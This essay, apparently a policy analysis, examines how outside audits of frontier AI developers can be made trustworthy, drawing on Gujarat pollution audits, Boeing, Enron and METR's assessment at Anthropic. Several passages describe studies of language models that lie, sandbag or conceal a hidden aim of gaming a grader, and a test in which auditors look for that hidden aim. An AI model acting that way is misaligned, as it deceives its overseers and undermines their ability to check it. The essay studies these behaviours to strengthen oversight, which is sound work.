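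In the first task, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Goyal and his co-authors trained 1,650 small models with different amounts of bias. Letting the probe see inside the model reduced its average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap between the groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes. Using a larger probe also helped more than letting it see inside the model.

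This makes sense because the bias is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and an auditor can estimate an average better by asking more questions. Suppose a bank's model approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women. If the auditor submits 50 applications from each group, her estimate of the gap will typically be wrong by about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the gap. With 5,000 from each, the typical error falls to about 1 point.

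In the second task, when the auditor asked for a model's answer to one input, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer without looking suspicious. The probe had to detect these substitutions in 1,500 small models. As in *EvalDetectBench*, guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1.

When the probe was given only yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score then added 0.08, the last internal layer added 0.06, and the first internal layer added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Either input could have produced a plain "yes", but the first layer probably retains more information about which input the model received. Once the probe had access to the internal layers, more queries improved its score, though the benefit levelled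 off at about 100 queries per model.

In the third task, the probe had to detect whether a language model was lying. The team used four openly available models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and transcripts in which a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. Access again mattered most, but almost all of the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 to the average score. Each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less.

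In this task, more transcripts could partly replace access to the model's internal layers. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internal layers, the probe scored 0.90 on average. With one internal layer, it scored 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. The tradeoff varied by model. For Mistral's model, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers, so a rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little access to another.

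Goyal and his co-authors conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. A developer that won't show its model's internals might agree to answer many more queries, which could work just as well for a bias audit. For the example claim, more queries would be a poor substitute if the auditor suspected deception, because access mattered most in the two tasks that involved deception. She would get more of the answers that a dishonest developer, or a model deliberately underperforming, could most easily fake.

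These were small simulated audits, and the results may not carry over to frontier models. The models in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input. The researchers trained each probe on examples with known correct answers, which a real auditor seldom has. The probes also could not follow up on a suspicious answer, as a human auditor can. In the second task, the developer passed on real internal data from the wrong input, but a more determined developer might invent the data.

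Even full access may not enable an auditor to detect unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, such as a model pretending not to know something. For some kinds, more access or more data made the results worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned features specific to one kind of lie.

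*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment with human auditors. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed an automatic grader would reward, even when users would not want it, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then looked for anything worrying. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

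This is suggestive, but only four teams took part. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a 1 in 4 chance that it was the team without access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more. The training data included documents about the grader's flaws, a clue that auditors might not have when looking for a real hidden aim.

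### Why developers refuse access, and what they can offer instead

Developers worry first about trade secrets. Even with limited access, researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. An auditor who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of the leading developers in this industry group, supports outside assessment "where appropriate". It warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if doing so would expose a company's secrets or require infrastructure that the company can't share securely.

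Privacy is another concern, because training data and user conversations can contain personal information. Audits also create security risks. To measure a model's full ability, an auditor may need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and a dishonest auditor could use that version to plan an attack. If an auditor's notes on how to get past the filters leaked, criminals could use them. Companies also fear that an auditor will find something embarrassing or illegal, and audits take up staff time.

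Most of these objections concern how a developer gives access rather than whether it should. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. When one company considers buying another, a small "clean team" may read the confidential files in a closed room and keep them from colleagues who could exploit them. An AI developer could similarly give an auditor a monitored laptop, let her read documents only on site, and close her account when the work ends. She could run approved analyses of the model's internals through a controlled connection without being able to copy the weights. Different auditors could each see a different part of the company, though each would then find it harder to notice problems that involve several parts.

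In August 2026, Google and several partners tried a technical solution, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The pilot put Google's model weights and the evaluators' questions inside an enclave, much as in *Attestable Audits*, but it used a GPU and a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the research institute that Brundage leads. OpenMined, whose software ran the process, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the questions or the model's answers, and that the evaluators could not see the weights.

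The pilot still required some trust in Google. MINT Research reports that the evaluators could not inspect all the code, and that Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. The model was small enough to fit on one GPU, and the partners published no safety score. They estimated from Nvidia's measurements that the method needed less than 5 per cent more computing, and found that legal agreements and code review were the main burden. The method also protects only black-box tests. It could keep a government's cyberattack questions secret from a developer, but it would not give an auditor access to the developer's other models, records or staff.

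Someone has to decide what the auditor may see. Charnock, Williams and their co-authors propose that evaluators should get whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and explains it. Brundage and colleagues would also let an auditor draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors can. An independent body would settle disputes. If auditors could not draw that negative conclusion, a developer that expected an embarrassing finding would do better to withhold the records.

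## Why the auditor has to be trusted too

Suppose a developer gives its auditor everything she asks for, and she concludes that the example claim is true. Her readers still see almost none of the evidence, so they need a reason to believe part 6 of the claim, that she is competent and was free to reach the opposite conclusion.

Readers can find out who chose an auditor, who pays her, who decides what she may publish, and whether anyone checks her work, even though they can't directly check whether she is honest.

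### What an auditor loses by being honest

Let *V* be what a client is worth to an audit firm in future business, and *q* the chance that the client leaves after a bad report. Let *R* be what the firm loses if someone discovers that it approved a false claim, and *c* the chance of discovery. By the same reasoning as for a developer's own honesty, a firm that cares only about money tells the truth when

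*c* × *R* > *q* × *V*.

Say a developer's business is worth $5 million to an audit firm over the next few years, and the developer has a 60 per cent chance of leaving after a bad report. Honesty then costs the firm $3 million on average. If exposure would cost it $20 million, honesty pays only if the chance of exposure is above 15 per cent. That is a high chance for confidential work that nobody else is likely to repeat.

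There are two obvious ways to change this calculation. If someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, *q* falls to zero and she loses nothing by giving bad news. If someone repeats a sample of her measurements, *c* rises.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Economists have tried both remedies together in a large experiment. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting kinds of factory to undergo a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose a private auditor and negotiated and paid the fee, and the auditor's measurements went to the state's pollution regulator.

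Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group, 240 factories kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made these changes over two years:

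1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

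On these figures, a passed audit was almost no evidence that a factory complied. Of every 100 factories, 59 broke the limit and auditors reported 7. Auditors therefore passed 93, and if the 7 reports were right, 52 of those 93 were breaking the limit. For a reader who knew nothing else about a factory, learning that it had passed should have lowered the estimated chance of a violation only from 59 per cent to 56 per cent.

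Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. If the same reduction applied to the 52 false passes, about 10 of the remaining 51 passes would be false, so a passed factory would have about a 20 per cent chance of breaking the limit. That error rate would still be high, but a pass would now be some evidence of compliance.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported much more honestly under the new one but kept misreporting under the old one. This is the most useful result for part 6. It suggests that an auditor's honesty depends less on her character than on who hired her, so a reader who checks only her reputation and qualifications could miss the main problem.

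The factories also cut pollution in response, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its audit rules in 2015.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It may also overstate how well the same package would work for AI. An engineer can check a smoke measurement by repeating it with standard equipment. Someone could also rerun part of a cyberattack test, but no instrument measures whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors. If only three organisations can examine a frontier model and all three hope to work with the developer again, choosing between them at random won't help much. Central payment is easier to copy, since developers could pay into a fund that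 someone else controls.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays them. The FAA once chose these engineers, and they reported to it. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, they reported to Boeing managers.

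According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS could originally move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, where it could rely on a single sensor. Some of the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know.

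In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA had known about this test, but it found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

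Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

The engineers acting for the FAA gave it expertise and may have been perfectly competent, but Boeing still controlled their careers. In a 2016 survey that the House committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

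In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act for it, required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and made it illegal to interfere with the engineers' work. The agency had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and only allowed it to do so again, to a limited extent, in September 2025. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the system to protect its engineers better, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoffs.

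Most safety testing of AI models follows the Boeing pattern, in which the developer's own employees do the testing and the developer sets their pay. Outside evaluators who work in a developer's offices look similar, but another organization employs them. That difference is worth protecting, for example by limiting how soon an evaluator can take a job with the developer.

### Auditing the auditors

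The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from consulting and other services. A partner who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have put both sources of income at risk.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 reduced that conflict without ending it. American companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors hires them, and the act bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. The board inspects the largest firms every year and pays for the work with fees on listed companies and brokers, so no audit firm can withdraw the board's funding.

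The board's inspectors check whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on finished audits. They found too little in 40 per cent of the audits they examined in 2022, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The four biggest firms did better, at 26 per cent in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2024. These percentages don't apply to all audits, because inspectors often pick ones that look risky. Accounts can also be accurate even if the auditor did too little work on them. The findings still show that well-paid, experienced auditors often sign opinions that their evidence doesn't support, even when they have detailed standards and know their work may be inspected.

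Inspections seem to help. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of American-listed companies, some in countries that let the board's inspectors in and some in countries that did not. The auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

Auditors can also corrupt the staff of the regulator that inspects them. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to examine. A board employee who hoped for a job at KPMG leaked some of the information to former board employees already at the firm, who passed it on. KPMG staff then went back over the listed audits to improve the paperwork. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A regulator that tests AI auditors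 by planting errors or repeating measurements would also have to keep its list of planned tests secret from them.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), raises all of these issues. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They interviewed about fifteen of Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

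METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, and Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Its figures for those models therefore depend on Anthropic's own test records.

The main estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. The lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than their rivals. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled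 in speed, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

Readers can judge the benchmark argument for themselves. The rest is harder to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks and forecasts bear on whether the acceleration will continue, which matters more to a government than the exact speed last summer.

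Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. If the evidence were clear, readers would lose little from the redactions as long as they believed METR had reported it honestly. But another competent team might interpret such ambiguous evidence differently, and readers have no way to find out.

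Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since a company that thinks AI is advancing too fast has a reason not to teach its rivals how to go faster. But a company would also withhold the same information to protect its lead, and outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons was behind a particular redaction.

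The dispute has reached the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

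Byrne (2026) replied that day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted the reasons for keeping the material from the public but argued that they did not justify withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risks. Anthropic's stated reason applies less to this request, because members of Parliament are not building a rival model. The remaining danger is a leak, which a supervised reading room would reduce. A second reader with technical advisers could also help the public by confirming or disputing METR's interpretation, which METR can't do itself.

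METR's terms let it say publicly that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, a right that many auditors would want. Without that right, readers might have taken the published evidence for the whole case. Because of it, they also know that Anthropic cancelled, midway through the work, a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but nobody outside the company can now say what the check would have found.

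### How independent is METR?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators should have expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they examine. METR does well on financial independence. It takes no fees from the developers it assesses, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it would not go bankrupt if a company stopped working with it.

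METR does depend on companies for access. According to its home page, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and free use of models. In the formula above, *V* includes whatever the auditor wants from the client, and METR wants access to frontier AI because its purpose is to inform the public about it. Bot Mutiny reports METR's own warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

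Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and close personal ties to the people it examines. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic if the rules for accountants applied.

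One member of METR's team for the November assessment had talked to Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. In finance, American law is stricter about some job moves between auditors and the companies they audit. An audit firm generally has to wait a year before auditing a company whose finance chief came from the firm's own audit team.

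METR's conduct is evidence on the other side. It publicly faulted Anthropic's February and August risk reports, which was awkward for the company. The estimate that progress had doubled in speed was less awkward, because Anthropic's chief executive had already been warning that AI was speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so at least the team was not confirming its own forecast.

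This record is a good reason to believe that METR tries to be honest. It is weaker evidence of what METR would do if a harsh report might end its access, because Anthropic has so far responded to criticism by giving it more access. METR also said that the methods it used in its 2025 review of an Anthropic report would not withstand a developer that was trying to game them, and an auditor's honesty does not improve its ability to detect gaming.

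Anthropic's terms have become better for evaluators over a few months. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed one section of the August risk report, the company could veto the whole review. In the November assessment, it could redact any non-public information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October for a team of six. The company can't veto the team's findings and may redact only material in categories defined in advance. But Anthropic decides whether something belongs in a category, so the company under examination settles any disagreement about redaction. An outside arbitrator with access to the material could settle these disagreements without publishing any of it.

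Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The two roles are alike in where people work, but less alike in their powers. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't end their visit or redact their reports. This difference could narrow, because Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments might support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

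The developer also decides which evaluators to invite. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that had announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Accenture is far too large to depend on one partner, but its overlapping roles as evaluator and business partner resemble the overlap Congress restricted after Enron.

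Developers need to trust evaluators as well. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so companies can reasonably ask about its security before giving it access to their files.

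The arrangements described so far compare like this:

| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Report goes to the regulator | No routine repeat measurements |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central fund | Report goes to the regulator | Independent engineers |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing | Boeing controlled much of what reached the FAA | The FAA |
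| US financial audit | Independent directors | The audited company | The law requires a public opinion | PCAOB inspectors |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors, plus free model use from Anthropic | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | METR's own reviewers |

### The White House accord and the Illinois law

Outside audits of frontier developers are about to become more common. Six companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, a signatory, describes the pledge as one to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators".

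A company could keep that pledge in very different ways. "Evaluators" might spend a week sending prompts to a finished model, whereas "auditors" in the sense used by Brundage and colleagues would examine the whole company. The description doesn't define independence either. An evaluator might own no shares in the developer but sell it consulting services, or take no money from it but still need its goodwill. "Partner with" also leaves open whether the public sees the result. Six companies could all meet the deadline and give outsiders six kinds of assurance that can't be compared. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, raised a similar concern at a conference in October, saying that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare.

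The accord might still help. A company that has promised to hire an auditor has to explain itself if it doesn't, and a contract with one auditor makes it harder to claim that audits are impossible. Readers could judge each company's choice by whether the contract lets the auditor publish bad news, report a redaction and disclose a refused request.

An Illinois law, SB 315, makes audits of frontier developers compulsory from 2028. This removes the weakest point of any voluntary scheme, which is that a developer can decline to be audited. But the audits may still be uninformative. Gujarat's factories were also legally required to have audits, which for years barely distinguished clean factories from dirty ones. If developers in Illinois choose and pay their auditors and nobody repeats any of the work, Gujarat's old system is a better guide to the results than its new one.

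Illinois auditors will also need standards to audit against. Financial auditors can point to a rule that a company broke, and Gujarat's auditors could point to a meter reading. Unless someone writes standards for AI audits before 2028, an auditor may be able to confirm only that a developer followed its own framework. Publication matters too, because if a report goes only to the developer and a state office, the public has to trust two institutions in place of the developer. A short public summary listing what the auditor requested and did not receive would fix much of this while revealing few secrets.

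### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Even an honest audit may change nothing if no one can enforce its findings. Once the reports in Gujarat became accurate, factories had a reason to clean up because the regulator could close them or have their water and electricity cut off. After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for twenty months. Neither METR nor any other private evaluator has such power.

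Developers do fix some of the problems outsiders find. When METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its live systems. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's word for the repair. An audit contract could avoid this by paying for a second visit, in which the auditor repeats the attacks that worked the first time.

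If a developer ignores a finding, somebody else has to respond. Customers and investors can do so only if they see the report. Governments can demand more, and Mowshowitz urges the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted assessment and for whatever else the company knows about the pace of its research. A subpoena would give the evidence to people Anthropic did not choose. But most legislators could not interpret it without expert help, and many of the qualified experts have worked for AI developers or hope to be invited back.
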